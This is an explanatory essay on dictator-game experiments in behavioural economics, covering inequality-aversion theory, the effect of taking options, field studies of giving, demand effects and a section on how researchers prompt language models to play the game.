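# How the available options and the wording change giving in dictator games, in people and in language models

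## The dictator game and what giving was taken to show

In the dictator game, one person, the dictator, decides alone how to divide a sum of money with a second person, the recipient. Economists and psychologists have run this experiment since the 1980s to find out whether people care about what strangers receive. Most dictators give something, and many researchers have taken this as evidence that they do care. Researchers now also run the game with language models, the AI systems behind chat assistants, which often split the money equally. In both cases, the amount given can change with seemingly minor details, such as which transfers the rules allow, how the dictator got the money, or even just the wording of the instructions.

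Suppose an experimenter gives Ann $10 and tells her that she may pass any part of it to Ben, who sits in another room and whom she will never meet. She keeps the rest, and Ben makes no decisions. Ann is the dictator. The $10 is the endowment, the money the players hold before the dictator decides. Ann's choice set is the transfers she can make, here anything from $0 to $10.

Ann's gift cannot be a strategic response to what Ben might do, because he cannot refuse the money, repay her or punish her, and he does not know who she is. A person who wanted only money would keep all $10. However, the experimenter may still see what Ann gives, and critics of the game later emphasized this.

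### Where the game came from

The dictator game grew out of the ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Proposers usually offer 40 to 50 percent. Generous offers are hard to interpret, since a selfish proposer who fears rejection will also offer a large share.

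Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*, asked 161 students in a Cornell psychology class to divide $20 with an anonymous classmate who could not reject the division. Each student could either keep $18 and give $2 or split the money evenly. Of the 161, 122 (76%) chose the even split. The experimenters had promised to pay eight randomly drawn pairs according to their answers, so List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, is not quite right to call the choice hypothetical.

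The same students then chose between sharing $10 evenly with someone who had split evenly in the first round and sharing $12 evenly with someone who had taken the $18. Choosing the fair partner cost them a dollar, and 74% did so, including 88% of those who had split evenly themselves and 31% of those who had taken the $18. So, at least across two tasks in one sitting, people who behaved fairly in the first were much more likely to pay for fairness in the second.

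Later experimenters copied the version of the dictator game in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (1994). Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues compared it with the ultimatum game, with and without real pay, using sums of $5 and $10. Dictators sat in one room and recipients in another, and each dictator wrote a division on a sheet of paper. With real pay, the two games produced significantly different results, and doubling the money did not change this. Forsythe and colleagues concluded that fairness alone could not explain offers in the ultimatum game, and that some of the generosity came from caution about rejection.

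About 20 percent of their dictators still gave half, about 60 percent gave something less than half, and about 20 percent gave nothing. In 1986, 76 percent had split the money evenly, but those students could give only a tenth or half of their $20. The two experiments also differed in stakes, pay and subjects, so comparing them reveals little about why fewer people split evenly. But the share who split evenly can't be read as a measure of fairness without knowing what other amounts they could have given.

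### The human baseline

The usual reference point for human giving is Engel's (2011) *Dictator games*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many experiments) that covers well over a hundred papers and 616 experimental conditions. The mean gift is about 28 percent of the endowment, and dictators gave nothing on average in only six conditions. Few dictators give 28 percent, however. *An Outline of the Dictator Game*, a master's thesis by Lehtinen (2024) that reviews the field, reports that roughly 36 percent of dictators gave nothing, 17 percent gave exactly half, and a little over 5 percent gave everything, which leaves about four in ten who gave some other amount. The mean can therefore change because givers give more or less, or because the share of dictators who give nothing changes. According to Lehtinen, differences in the mean between experiments come mainly from the share who give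 nothing.

The pool also includes games in which the recipient was a charity or someone in need, and games in which the experimenter multiplied whatever the dictator gave, both of which raise giving. List, drawing on a survey of more standard versions, puts the typical gift nearer 20 percent. In some of the pooled experiments, the same people acted as both dictator and recipient, which brings back a little of the mutual dependence the game was meant to remove.

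Engel found no significant overall effect of presenting the game in a different frame, but the frames varied so much, from religious cues to buying and selling, that effects in opposite directions could have canceled out. Engel also found no significant effect of letting dictators take money as well as give it. Zhang and Ortmann reanalyzed Engel's data in 2014 and found that the other results held up well. But when they coded the taking experiments differently, the option to take substantially reduced giving.

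### From gifts to preferences

Ann could have kept all $10 but gave Ben $3, and nothing Ben could do explains the gift. If people choose what they prefer, she must prefer having $7 while Ben has $3 to having $10 while he has nothing. Economists call this a social preference, a preference that depends on others' payoffs as well as one's own. It does not make Ann irrational. As List points out, the axioms of economic choice theory don't specify whether people care about others' income, and economists had added the assumption of selfishness for convenience.

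In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, gave the idea its best-known mathematical form. They proposed that some people are inequality averse: they count unequal payoffs as a loss, whichever side of the inequality they are on. For two players, i and j, with money payoffs xᵢ and xⱼ, the utility of player i is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ · max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ · max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

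The first term is the player's own money. The second is the loss from being behind, which is αᵢ for every dollar by which j has more than i. The third is the loss from being ahead, which is βᵢ for every dollar by which i has more than j. Only one of the two losses can apply at a time. Fehr and Schmidt assume that βᵢ is no larger than αᵢ, so that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead, and that βᵢ is at least 0 and less than 1. A person with βᵢ = 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar to reduce their lead by a dollar, which they thought implausible. A purely selfish person has both parameters at zero.

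In the dictator game, how much Ann gives depends almost entirely on β. If she gives Ben g of her 10 dollars, and g is no more than 5, she keeps 10 − g and is ahead by 10 − 2g, so her utility is 10 − g − β(10 − 2g). Each further dollar she gives costs her one dollar and narrows the gap by two, which changes her utility by 2β − 1. With β = 0.6, her utility is 10 − 6 = 4 if she keeps everything and 5 if she splits evenly, so she splits. With β = 0.3, keeping everything gives her a utility of 7, so she keeps it all. She never gives more than half, because she would then lose money and also fall behind Ben.

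The formula therefore allows two kinds of dictator, those who give half and those who give nothing, with indifference at exactly β = 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt say plainly that the data refute this, since most of the dictators in the 1994 experiment gave something in between. Their repair is to let the loss from being ahead grow faster than the gap does. If, for example, Ann's loss were the square of her lead divided by 24, her best gift would be $2. The repair works, but it means that a dictator's gift tests the general idea of inequality aversion much less sharply than the formula itself. Almost any gift up to half will fit some curve. (Gifts above half, which Engel's pool does contain, will not.)

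The theory's predictions are firmer when the game changes, because only payoffs enter its formula. If the experimenter adds an option, the old options keep their utilities, so a dictator who used to give $2 can switch to the new option but has no reason to switch to giving nothing. If the experimenter rewrites the instructions but keeps the payoffs, every utility stays the same. Fehr and Schmidt knew that people cooperate more in a game labeled "community game" than in the same game labeled "Wall Street Game", which seemed to contradict the theory. They suggested that the label changes what players expect of each other. That may be so, but it can't explain an effect of wording in a dictator game, where the recipient makes no choices.

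Inequality has to be measured from some reference point. They chose equal payoffs because laboratory subjects arrive as equals and get their roles by chance, but they left room for other reference points. When one player has worked for the money, for example, equality may no longer be the natural choice. The theory can accommodate such a case, but if the reference point can change with the situation, the formula makes no prediction until someone specifies what the reference point is.

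Fehr and Schmidt also predicted that if α and β are properties of the individual, a person's behaviour should correlate across situations. A researcher could then estimate α and β from one game and use them to forecast what the same person does in another. Fehr and Schmidt recommended running this test, which is more demanding than showing that most people give something.

### What an experimenter can change

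An experimenter might also let Ann take money from Ben. When List ran an experiment with this taking option, many fewer dictators gave.

Alternatively, the experimenter can keep the options and their payoffs the same but change where the money came from, for instance by having Ann earn the $10 at a task. Ann may then have an entitlement, a claim to the money that others would recognise.

In a wording change, the experimenter changes only the instructions, for example by using "keeping" instead of "giving", while the options, payoffs and source of the money stay the same. If choices shift because of how a decision is presented, the shift is a framing effect. An effect of wording is a bigger problem for the standard inference than an effect of where the money came from. A person who cares about fairness might well treat earned money differently from a windfall, but it is much less clear why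 a different verb should matter to them.

### How a language model plays

A language model continues a text one piece at a time, sampling each piece from probabilities over possible continuations. To have a model play the dictator game, a researcher writes the rules into a prompt and takes the division from the model's reply. The prompt usually consists of a system prompt, which gives standing instructions, followed by a user message, which gives the task. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), the system prompt describes the model as a decision maker paired with another player, and the user message instructs it to divide $100 and output only a whole number, the amount for the other player. Two other versions add the word "generous" or "selfish" before "decision maker". The added word assigns the model a persona, a character or set of traits to adopt,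 whereas an experimenter can't give a human subject a trait by adding an adjective to the instructions.

A model may reply differently each time it gets the same prompt, so researchers run the prompt many times, each in a fresh conversation, and study the distribution of replies. How much the replies vary depends partly on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. Near zero, the model gives almost the same reply every time. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve published studies and found no common practice. Three used temperature 0, five used 1, and the rest did something else. Only four of the twelve reported how often the model failed to give a usable answer.

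Repeating one prompt doesn't show whether its particular wording affected the result, so in *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions and ran each ten times, for up to 100 observations per model and condition. They tested eight models, all since superseded, and then varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit one at a time. The models answered in free text, and each then converted its own answers into numbers. Einwiller and colleagues dropped refusals and malformed replies.

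Their procedure differs from the 2026 prompt, which demands a bare number, and from the dictator prompt in *BehaviorBench* (2026), which calls for one concrete choice with the amount in square brackets. The three differ in answer format, meaning whether a model replies freely or picks from listed options, and how it must write its answer. When Wang and colleagues replaced open answers with multiple choice, the outputs of all four models they tested changed significantly in about half of the games. A list of options may also be coarser than the range it replaces, which changes the choice set too.

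When 36 percent of human dictators give nothing, this reflects differences between people, each of whom usually decided once, whereas a model that gives nothing in 36 of 100 runs shows chance variation within one system under one prompt. The inference from Ann's gift to her preferences also depends on the gift costing her $3, and a model that writes "5" gives up nothing it could have spent. The review *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024) describes an early test by Brookins and DeBacker in which a model gave more than people do and never kept everything. The division alone cannot show whether the model was concerned for the other player or only gave the answer that its training text made most likely.

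When people or models give different amounts under different options or wording, it is hard to know what their giving shows. If a dictator gives $3 under one set of options or one wording and nothing under another, the $3 may have reflected a disposition, a tendency the dictator carries from one situation to the next, which the second situation overrode or engaged differently. Or it may have reflected only what the first situation called for.

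## What happens when dictators may also take

If Ann gives Ben $3 because she cares how much he ends up with, she should still give $3 when she may also take some of his money, since she doesn't want to take any. List tested this with University of Maryland undergraduates in the spring of 2005, and most of the giving disappeared when taking was allowed.

### List's four groups

List gave every player $5 and then gave each dictator another $5. Dictators and recipients sat in different rooms and had no contact. Each dictator played under only one set of rules, so the comparisons are between different people.

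In the baseline group, a dictator could pass the recipient anything from $0 to $5 in steps of 50 cents. In the group that List called Take ($1), dictators could also take $1 from the recipient. Dictators in Take ($5) could take as much as $5, which made doing nothing the midpoint of their options. Taking the full $5 would leave them with $15 and the recipient with nothing.

The Earnings group had the same options as the Take ($5) group, but its players worked for their money. Before the game, people in both rooms spent 30 minutes sorting and handling a charity's fund-raising mail. List told them that people in the dictators' room had earned $10 for this and people in the recipients' room had earned $5.

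| Group | Dictators | Lowest transfer allowed | Share who gave | Mean transfer | Median transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24 | $0 | 71% | $1.33 | $1.00 |
| Take ($1) | 46 | −$1 | 35% | $0.33 | $0.00 |
| Take ($5) | 50 | −$5 | 10% | −$2.48 | −$4.50 |
| Earnings | 47 | −$5 | 6% | −$1.00 | $0.00 |

A negative transfer moves money from the recipient to the dictator. The baseline resembled other dictator games, with 17 of the 24 dictators giving something and a mean gift of about a quarter of the extra $5. Adding a single option to take $1 halved the share of givers, to 16 of 46, and the option to take $5 cut it to 5 of 50. List reports both drops as statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

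The fall in the mean is less informative than the fall in the share of givers. The mean drops if dictators who would have chosen $0 take money instead, even if no giver changes their choice. The share of givers would not fall for this reason, because dictators in the other three groups could make every gift available to baseline dictators.

Many dictators who could take money still took less than the rules allowed, whereas someone who wanted only money would have taken the maximum. In Take ($1), most dictators did not take the dollar. In Take ($5), the median transfer was −$4.50, so at most half of the dictators took the full $5.

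In the Earnings group, 31 of 47 dictators (66%) neither gave nor took, 13 took something and 3 gave. They had the same options and payoffs as the dictators in Take ($5), but far fewer of them took, so the half hour of work must account for the difference. Because the recipients had worked too, the dictators may have been respecting their claim to the money, but the result alone can't rule out some other effect of the work.

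### What inequality aversion predicts

Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives a definite prediction for List's game. Suppose Ann is a dictator who transfers t dollars to Ben, where t is negative if she takes. She ends up with 10 − t and he ends up with 5 + t, so she is ahead by 5 − 2t. As long as t is no more than 2.50, her utility is

U = 10 − t − β(5 − 2t) = 10 − 5β + (2β − 1)t

As in the simpler game, each extra dollar the dictator transfers changes her utility by 2β − 1. If her β is above 0.5, she transfers $2.50, which leaves both players with $7.50. With β = 0.6, her utility is 7.50 if she gives $2.50, 7.00 if she gives nothing, 6.80 if she takes $1 and 6.00 if she takes $5.

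If a dictator's β is below 0.5, she makes the lowest transfer the rules allow, which is $0 in the baseline, −$1 in Take ($1) and −$5 in the other two groups. With β = 0.3, her utility is 8.50 if she gives nothing, 8.90 if she takes $1 and 10.50 if she takes $5.

So a taking option should matter only to dictators who would have given nothing without it. Everyone with a β above 0.5 should give $2.50 in all four groups, so the share of givers should be the same in each, apart from chance differences between the groups. If 71 percent is the right share, List should have seen about 33 givers in Take ($1), 35 in Take ($5) and 33 in Earnings, but he saw 16, 5 and 3. The prediction is the same if players ignore the $5 that everyone received and think only about the dictator's extra $5, because the equal $5 payments cancel out and the best gift is still $2.50.

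Fehr and Schmidt's modified theory, in which the loss from being ahead grows faster than the gap, does not solve the problem either. If Ann's best choice is to give $1 when she can only give, that is still her best choice when she can also take. She would switch to taking only if her preferences changed, and the theory assumes that they don't.

Cox, List and colleagues (2016), in *Moral Costs and Rational Choice*, showed that the problem extends beyond one formula to most models of social preference, which assume that preferences are convex. In a game like List's, this means that a person's satisfaction rises up to one best transfer and falls beyond it. When the rules forbid taking, a dictator whose best transfer is −$1 will choose $0, the nearest option left. The share choosing $0 in the baseline should therefore equal the share choosing either $0 or −$1 in Take ($1). The actual shares were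 29 percent in the baseline and 65 percent in Take ($1).

### A weaker requirement: consistency

Someone whose preferences are not convex may still be consistent. A dictator might most like to take $1 but, if he can't, prefer giving $2 to giving nothing. This is a little odd, but consistency requires only that he rank the options and always choose the highest-ranked one available.

If a consistent person chooses an option from a large set, they should still choose it after someone removes other options. Economists call this testable consequence of consistency Property α, after a formulation by the economist Amartya Sen. The rule also applies when an experimenter adds an option, as in List's experiment. A consistent dictator may then switch to the new option or stay put, but may not switch from one old option to another, such as from giving $2 to giving nothing.

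List's groups contained different people, so the test has to compare the share of dictators choosing each option. If the groups are alike, the share choosing any existing option should not rise when a new one is added. In the baseline, 7 of 24 dictators (29%) chose $0, so the share choosing $0 in Take ($1) should be 29% or less.

List's table does not give the number at $0 in Take ($1), but the other figures imply it:

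- The 16 givers gave an average of 31 percent of $5, or about $1.55 each, which comes to about $24.80.
- The mean transfer over all 46 dictators was $0.33, which comes to about $15.20.
- The gap of about $9.60 is the money that takers took. At $1 each, there were 9 or 10 takers.
- Subtracting the givers and takers from 46 leaves 20 or 21 dictators at $0, which is 43 to 46 percent.

Dictators could only give in steps of 50 cents, so the givers must have given $24.50 or $25.00 in total, and the total after subtracting what was taken must have been $15.00. At $1 per taker, only $25.00 gives a whole number of takers, so 10 dictators took money and 20 chose $0.

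The share of givers fell by 36 percentage points from the baseline to Take ($1), but only 22 percent of dictators took the dollar. Some people who would have given in the baseline must therefore have given nothing instead. That switch would be inconsistent, because they could also have given nothing in the baseline.

This is suggestive at best. With 24 people in one group and 46 in the other, a gap as large as that between 29 and 43 percent would occur by chance about one time in four. The calculation also assumes that List expressed the average gift as a percentage of $5, as he certainly did for the baseline. If he had used $6 for Take ($1), to include the dollar dictators could take, there would have been 15 takers and 15 dictators at $0, or 33 percent. That fits less well with his remark that nearly twice as many dictators took $5 in Take ($5) as took $1 in Take ($1), because at most 25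 can have taken $5.

Cox and colleagues read the same data differently. They plotted the individual choices and reported that only one old option, a gift of $1.50, gained share in Take ($1), where two dictators chose it. They concluded that the data were otherwise consistent with rational choice. This is hard to reconcile with List's published averages, which put the share of dictators choosing $0 above 29 percent on either reading. Still, on both accounts, List's experiment refutes convex preferences much more clearly than it refutes consistency.

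### Bardsley's experiments

The economist Nicholas Bardsley ran similar experiments before List did and published them in 2008 as *Dictator Game Giving*. Each compared a giving game with a taking game. In one experiment, dictators could give up to 3 units and take up to 2, in steps of a third of a unit. In another, which List calls the closest to his own, they could give up to 7 units and take up to 2. In a third, the giving and taking games had only one option in common.

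Bardsley found, as List did later, that people are much less willing to give when they may also take. Cox and colleagues applied both of their tests to Bardsley's first two experiments. The results contradicted convex preferences but almost entirely passed the test of consistency. In the experiment with gifts of up to 3 units, none of the existing options was chosen by a larger share of dictators when taking became possible. In the one with gifts of up to 7 units, the only exception was a gift of 1.5 units, which two dictators chose. So Bardsley's dictators seem to have moved from giving to taking, with no sign of the extra move to zero that List's averages suggest. The third experiment can't be used for this test, because the games must share more than one option to show whether people switch between existing ones.

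### Tests designed to catch inconsistency

Neither Bardsley nor List had set out to test consistency, so Cox and colleagues designed experiments to test it. In the 2016 version of their paper, 329 children aged three to seven divided stickers with a child from another school. In one setting, the dictator started with 8 stickers and the recipient with 4. Some children could give up to 4 stickers but not take any, while others could give or take up to 4.

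Children allowed only to give stickers gave an average of 1.49, while those also allowed to take them took an average of 0.70. Children this young respond to a taking option much as List's students did.

Of the 64 children who could take stickers, 41 chose not to. These 41 kept an average of 7.83 stickers, so they gave away almost nothing. The 53 children who could only give kept an average of 6.51. If children are consistent, the 41 would have made the same choices in the giving game, and the other 23 would have had to keep an average of about 4.16 stickers to bring the overall average down to 6.51. Those 23 would have had to give away nearly all of the 4 stickers they could give, even though they took stickers when they had the chance. That is not believable, so this is much better evidence of inconsistency than List's experiment provides.

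A later experiment, reported in *Moral Costs and Rational Choice* (Cox, List and colleagues, 2017), compared decisions made by the same person. Students at Georgia State University each made two decisions with the same recipient and were paid for one of them, picked at random. The larger choice sets let the dictator give up to $8 or take up to $8, and the smaller ones left out the more generous half. Dictators kept more for themselves when the generous options were gone, even when the division they had chosen from the larger set was still available. A dictator with a fixed ranking of the possible divisions would not do this.

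Korenok, Millner and Razzolini (2014) let dictators choose among the same final divisions of $20 in every condition, and varied only who held the money at the start. The 2024 version of *Moral Costs and Rational Choice*, by Cox, List and colleagues, adds their result that recipients ended up with $4.05 on average when the dictator started with all $20, and $6.31 when the recipient started with all of it and the dictator could only take. This difference is hard to explain with any theory in which only final payoffs matter.

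In List's experiment, adding an option to take made dictators less generous, but in the experiment by Korenok and colleagues, dictators who could get money only by taking it left the recipient with more. The two results are compatible because List added an option to a game of giving, while Korenok and colleagues replaced giving with taking and kept the final payoffs fixed. Together, they show that the possibility of taking does not by itself make people selfish, and that both the other options and the starting position matter.

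### Does the effect replicate?

Zhang and Ortmann (2014) recoded Engel's data in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*. Their recoding did more to remove an apparent conflict in the literature than to add independent evidence, because Engel's data include List's experiment.

*Rarer Actions* (Halliday, 2011) provides independent evidence from a taking experiment at the University of Cape Town in which a third player could punish the dictator. Each player received 20 points, worth one rand each. The dictator then received another 80 points and could give the recipient up to 40 of them, in steps of 5. The third player received 40 extra points and could spend them to reduce the dictator's earnings by three points for every point spent. In a second version, the dictator could also take up to 20 points, all that the recipient had.

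The taking option had about the same effect as in List's experiment, even with a punisher watching. The share of givers fell from 65 percent of 34 dictators to 29 percent of 31, and the mean transfer from 8.7 points to −4.2. About a third of the dictators took all 20 points. The share who neither gave nor took also fell, from 35 percent to about 6 percent.

Halliday asked the third players to say in advance how many points they would spend to punish the dictator for each possible transfer. They spent an average of 8.7 points on a dictator who took 20, and 4.3 on one who neither gave nor took. Each point spent took three from the dictator, who lost about 26 points in the first case and 13 in the second. Taking 20 points added about 13 points of punishment, so on average it still left the dictator better off.

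Third players also punished generosity more often when the dictator could take. In that version, 40 percent of them punished a gift of 40 points, compared with 11 percent when the dictator could only give. The gift left every player with 60 points, so an observer who dislikes inequality would have no reason to punish it. Halliday could not say whether the motive was spite or something else. The groups were small, with 35 third players in one version and 30 in the other.

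### When the recipient chooses to play

Abraham and Krčál (2026), in *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, suspected that the dictator game is so sensitive to a taking option because it is unlike anything in ordinary life. People rarely receive a windfall along with a request to share it with a stranger, but they do get requests for help, which they can grant or refuse. Abraham and Krčál therefore let the recipient decide whether to enter the game, and expected this to make giving steadier.

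The experiment took place in Brno, in the Czech Republic, with 288 students, half of them dictators. Dictators started with €15 and recipients with €5. A dictator could give up to €8 and, in the taking versions, could take up to €3. In two of the groups, recipients chose whether to enter the game. If a recipient stayed out, both players kept what they had. In the other two groups, entry was random. All dictators decided what to do if the recipient entered, without yet knowing whether this had happened.

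| Who decided on entry | Taking allowed? | Dictators | Share who gave | Mean transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random device | No | 33 | 64% | €1.27 |
| Random device | Yes | 38 | 42% | −€0.24 |
| Recipient | No | 36 | 50% | €1.67 |
| Recipient | Yes | 37 | 43% | −€0.32 |

When a random device decided whether recipients entered the game, the taking option lowered the share of givers from 64 to 42 percent. This replicates List's result, though the drop is smaller than the one from 74 to 34 percent that Cappelen and colleagues found in Denmark in 2013, and it is only borderline significant (p = 0.057, which matches a one-sided test). When recipients chose to enter, the share fell only from 50 to 43 percent, which could easily be chance. Abraham and Krčál conclude, from what they call preliminary evidence, that a taking option has a negligible effect on the share of givers when recipients opt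 in.

There is only weak evidence that opting in reduces the effect. One drop is significant and the other is not, but that doesn't show that the two drops differ from each other. The difference between them is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of 16, and Abraham and Krčál report that their result does not hold up when they test this difference.

The table also suggests that the drop was smaller with opt-in because fewer dictators gave in the game without taking, 50 percent against 64. Where taking was allowed, giving was almost the same in both groups, at 42 and 43 percent. If the opt-in game measured a steadier kind of generosity, more dictators should have given there than in the other group when taking was allowed. The taking option also reduced the mean transfer more when recipients chose to play, by about €2.00 against €1.50 in the other games.

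Abraham and Krčál also considered whether dictators might be rewarding recipients for trusting them, since a recipient who enters a game with taking risks losing money. They found no sign of this, as transfers were about the same whether the recipient chose to enter or a random device chose for them.

Finally, the experimenters asked dictators how much they thought recipients expected to get. When a random device, not the recipient, decided on entry, the average answer was about €1 if dictators could only give and about −€0.70 if they could also take. Dictators who could take therefore believed, on average, that these recipients expected to lose money. In the opt-in games the drop was smaller, from about €1.80 to €0.95, and not statistically significant.

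## The view that giving is an artefact of the experiment

Many dictators who give when they cannot take stop giving when they can. Bardsley considered two explanations. One is that the value people place on a transfer depends on which other transfers the rules allow. The other is that the gift is an artefact, a result that exists only because of the method of measurement. Bardsley thought his data favoured the artefact explanation.

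### Bardsley's argument

In the ordinary game, the only thing Ann can do is give. The psychologist Robert Kurzban points out in *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* that if she gives nothing, she will have come to the laboratory, read the instructions, done roughly nothing and collected the money. She may reasonably conclude that the experiment is about giving and that the experimenter expects her to give something. If she gives $3 for this reason, her gift is a demand effect, which is behaviour produced by participants' guesses about what the experimenter wants.

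If the rules also let Ann take Ben's money, she has less reason to think that the experimenter expects a gift. Giving nothing is then a middle option between giving and taking, so it no longer looks like a refusal to take part. Because concern for Ben's payoff would not disappear when the rules changed, Bardsley concluded that giving in dictator games does not reveal a concern for others that exists independently of the environment.

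This makes a gift in the laboratory poor evidence of whether people are generous or selfish. Kurzban adds that anyone who carries cash past a stranger could share it, and that he himself would look stingy by this measure. But that cash is his own, whereas a dictator's money is a windfall. A fair comparison needs people who receive a windfall without knowing that they are in an experiment.

### The bus stop in Las Vegas

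Winking and Mizer arranged this for a 2013 paper, *Natural-Field Dictator Game Shows No Altruistic Giving*. They approached people waiting alone at bus stops near casinos in Las Vegas. One assistant stood near the stop, then moved away and turned his back to take a phone call. A second assistant hurried past, pretended to find $20 in casino chips in his pocket, said he was late for a ride to the airport and offered the chips to the person waiting. The story is believable because chips are worth little to someone leaving the city.

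The first assistant then came back, which gave the person a chance to share. According to *Winking and Mizer (2013) on a Field Experiment with the Dictator Game* (2016), an outline of the paper, the experimenters waited 30 seconds before they revealed what was going on. In a second condition, the hurried man also mentioned that the person could split the chips with the other man. None of the 60 people in these two conditions gave away any chips. If 5 percent of people in this situation would share, the chance of finding no givers in a sample of 60 would be less than one in twenty.

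In a third condition, Winking and Mizer asked people at the same kind of bus stop to take part in a study, and most of them shared. The forum discussion *Are all dictator game results artifacts* quotes the procedure, in which each participant received $20 in real chips, some fake chips, and two envelopes marked "KEEP" and "GIVE". While the researcher's back was turned, they divided the real chips between the envelopes and added fake ones to make both envelopes feel about the same. A different assistant would later hand the contents of the "GIVE" envelopes to random people at bus stops.

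Kurzban wrote that if this method measures how much giving comes from people knowing they are in an experiment, the answer is "all of it", though he warned against making too much of one study in one population. The conditions also differed in several ways besides what people knew. As a commenter in the forum discussion pointed out, people who didn't know about the study had to start a conversation with a stranger within half a minute if they wanted to share, while the volunteers only had to fill an envelope. That envelope was also labelled "GIVE". So the study shows that people rarely share a windfall with a bystander on their own initiative, but it can't show how much of the difference came from their not knowing about the experiment.

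### The envelopes in Tilburg

A Dutch experiment changed fewer things at a time and had the opposite result. Stoop (2012), in *From the Lab to the Field*, put 40 transparent envelopes through the letterboxes of randomly chosen homes. Each contained two €5 notes and a card thanking a volunteer of Tilburg University, and had a postmark and another person's address so that it looked like a delivery error. The residents could return the money, keep it or take out part of it, and they did not know that anyone was studying them.

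Stoop gave the same kind of envelope to three other groups of 40, who knew they were in a study. These were students in a laboratory, city residents in a laboratory and city residents who read the instructions at home. He told them that nobody could link an envelope to a particular person, and they had to post or deliver it themselves, as the unaware residents did.

| Group | Knew about the study? | Envelopes returned with money, out of 40 |
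|---|---|---|
| Students in a laboratory | Yes | 23 |
| Residents in a laboratory | Yes | 17 |
| Residents at home | Yes | 16 |
| Residents at home | No | 20 |

The last two rows give the best comparison, because those groups differ mainly in what they knew. Residents who did not know about the study returned 50 percent of the envelopes, against 40 percent for those who did. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance, and Stoop acknowledged that he could reliably detect only large effects. Still, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 12 percentage points fewer returns among unaware residents to about 32 points more, which makes it unlikely that people in this situation are generous only because they know someone is studying them.

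However, the money in Stoop's envelopes belonged to someone else. A resident who kept it was closer to a dictator who takes than to one who declines to give, and many people who would never share a windfall would probably forward a stranger's letter. Stoop suggested that the addressee's claim to the money may have mattered more than being observed. The two field experiments therefore don't contradict each other, and only the one in Las Vegas concerns the kind of gift Bardsley was writing about.

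### Hiding the gift from the experimenter

Another approach lets dictators know they are in an experiment but prevents the experimenter from learning what each of them gives. Economists call this procedure double-blind because neither the recipient nor the experimenter can connect a gift to a person. Hoffman, McCabe and Smith introduced it to the dictator game in a 1994 paper with Shachat. Their dictators took money in private from envelopes padded with blank slips of paper, so that a sealed envelope felt the same whatever was left in it. Around six in ten kept all $10, compared with about two in ten in the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues. In 1996, Hoffman, McCabe and Smith removed the safeguards step by step, and giving rose as they did.

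These results suggest that some dictators give because the experimenter can see them, but later experiments found smaller effects. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) compares four studies of double-blind dictator games with one from Sierra Leone that varied whether a white foreigner was present. Across the five, giving fell by about 21 percent on average. The two studies by Hoffman and colleagues found the largest effects, while Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2012) found little effect.

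George Loewenstein suggested in 1999 that the large effects might be demand effects, because dictators who see an experimenter go to such lengths to hide their choices may well conclude that they are expected to keep the money. If Loewenstein is right, the experiments reveal little about what people do when nobody is watching, but they still support Bardsley's broader point that gifts follow cues in the procedure. Winking and Mizer hid the choices of their volunteers in Las Vegas in a similar way and most of them gave anyway, so secrecy does not eliminate giving when the rest of the procedure encourages it.

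### Paying to avoid the game

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) let dictators leave a $10 game with $9. The recipient then received nothing and never learned about the game. About a third of the dictators left. This is very hard to explain with a preference over payoffs, because a dictator who stayed could have kept $10 while the recipient still got nothing, or kept $9 and given $1. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, leaving is worth 9 − 9β and keeping everything is worth 10 − 10β, which is larger for every β below 1.

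*From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) describes an experiment by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2012) in which dictators could skip the game and still receive the most they could have earned by playing it. Some people who give when they have to play chose to skip it. A purely selfish person would be indifferent between skipping and playing, but someone who wants the recipient to have $3 should play and give it.

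These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that gifts simply reflect how much people want recipients to have. Some dictators give because they face a request, and would rather not face it. That fits Bardsley's account, but leaves open whose expectations matter. The experimenter saw who left, so leaving did little for a dictator who wanted the experimenter's approval. Dana, Cain and Dawes also ran a version in which recipients would never find out about the game, even if the dictator stayed and gave them money. Almost nobody paid to leave that version. The dictators who left the original game therefore seem to have worried mostly about what the recipient would think, and people could have the same worry outside a laboratory.

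### Asking dictators to give more or less

De Quidt and colleagues measured demand effects directly by deliberately creating them. Their dictators were American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and each divided $1 with another participant. Some read a weak message, in which the researchers said they expected participants who saw these instructions to give more, or less, than they normally would. Others read a strong message, in which the researchers said that giving more, or less, would do them a favour. A further group read no message.

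| Message | Mean gift, experiment with weak messages | Mean gift, experiment with strong messages |
|---|---|---|
| Give more | 38% | 43% |
| No message | 31% | 28% |
| Give less | 32% | 25% |

The messages are meant to put limits on the natural gift, which is what dictators would give if they had no wish to please the researchers. The ordinary instructions may put some hidden pressure on dictators to give. If the message asking for less is stronger than that pressure, it pushes the gift below the natural one. By the same reasoning, the message asking for more pushes the gift above the natural one. On this assumption, the natural gift lies between 32 and 38 percent according to the weak messages and between 25 and 43 percent according to the strong ones, and both ranges are far from zero.

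In another experiment, de Quidt and colleagues had the same people decide first without a message and then with a strong one. Across a dictator game and an investment game, about 65 percent changed their choice in the requested direction, 30 percent kept it the same and 5 percent moved it the opposite way. So most people will adjust a gift to please a researcher who asks openly, though the adjustment is usually much smaller than the gift.

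De Quidt and colleagues say the assumption behind the limits cannot be tested directly, and a defender of Bardsley can reject it. Every dictator in their experiments still received a dollar and a request to decide how much to pass on. If that request produces the gifts, adding a sentence about giving less than usual does not remove it, because a dictator can comply with both by giving 20 cents instead of 30.

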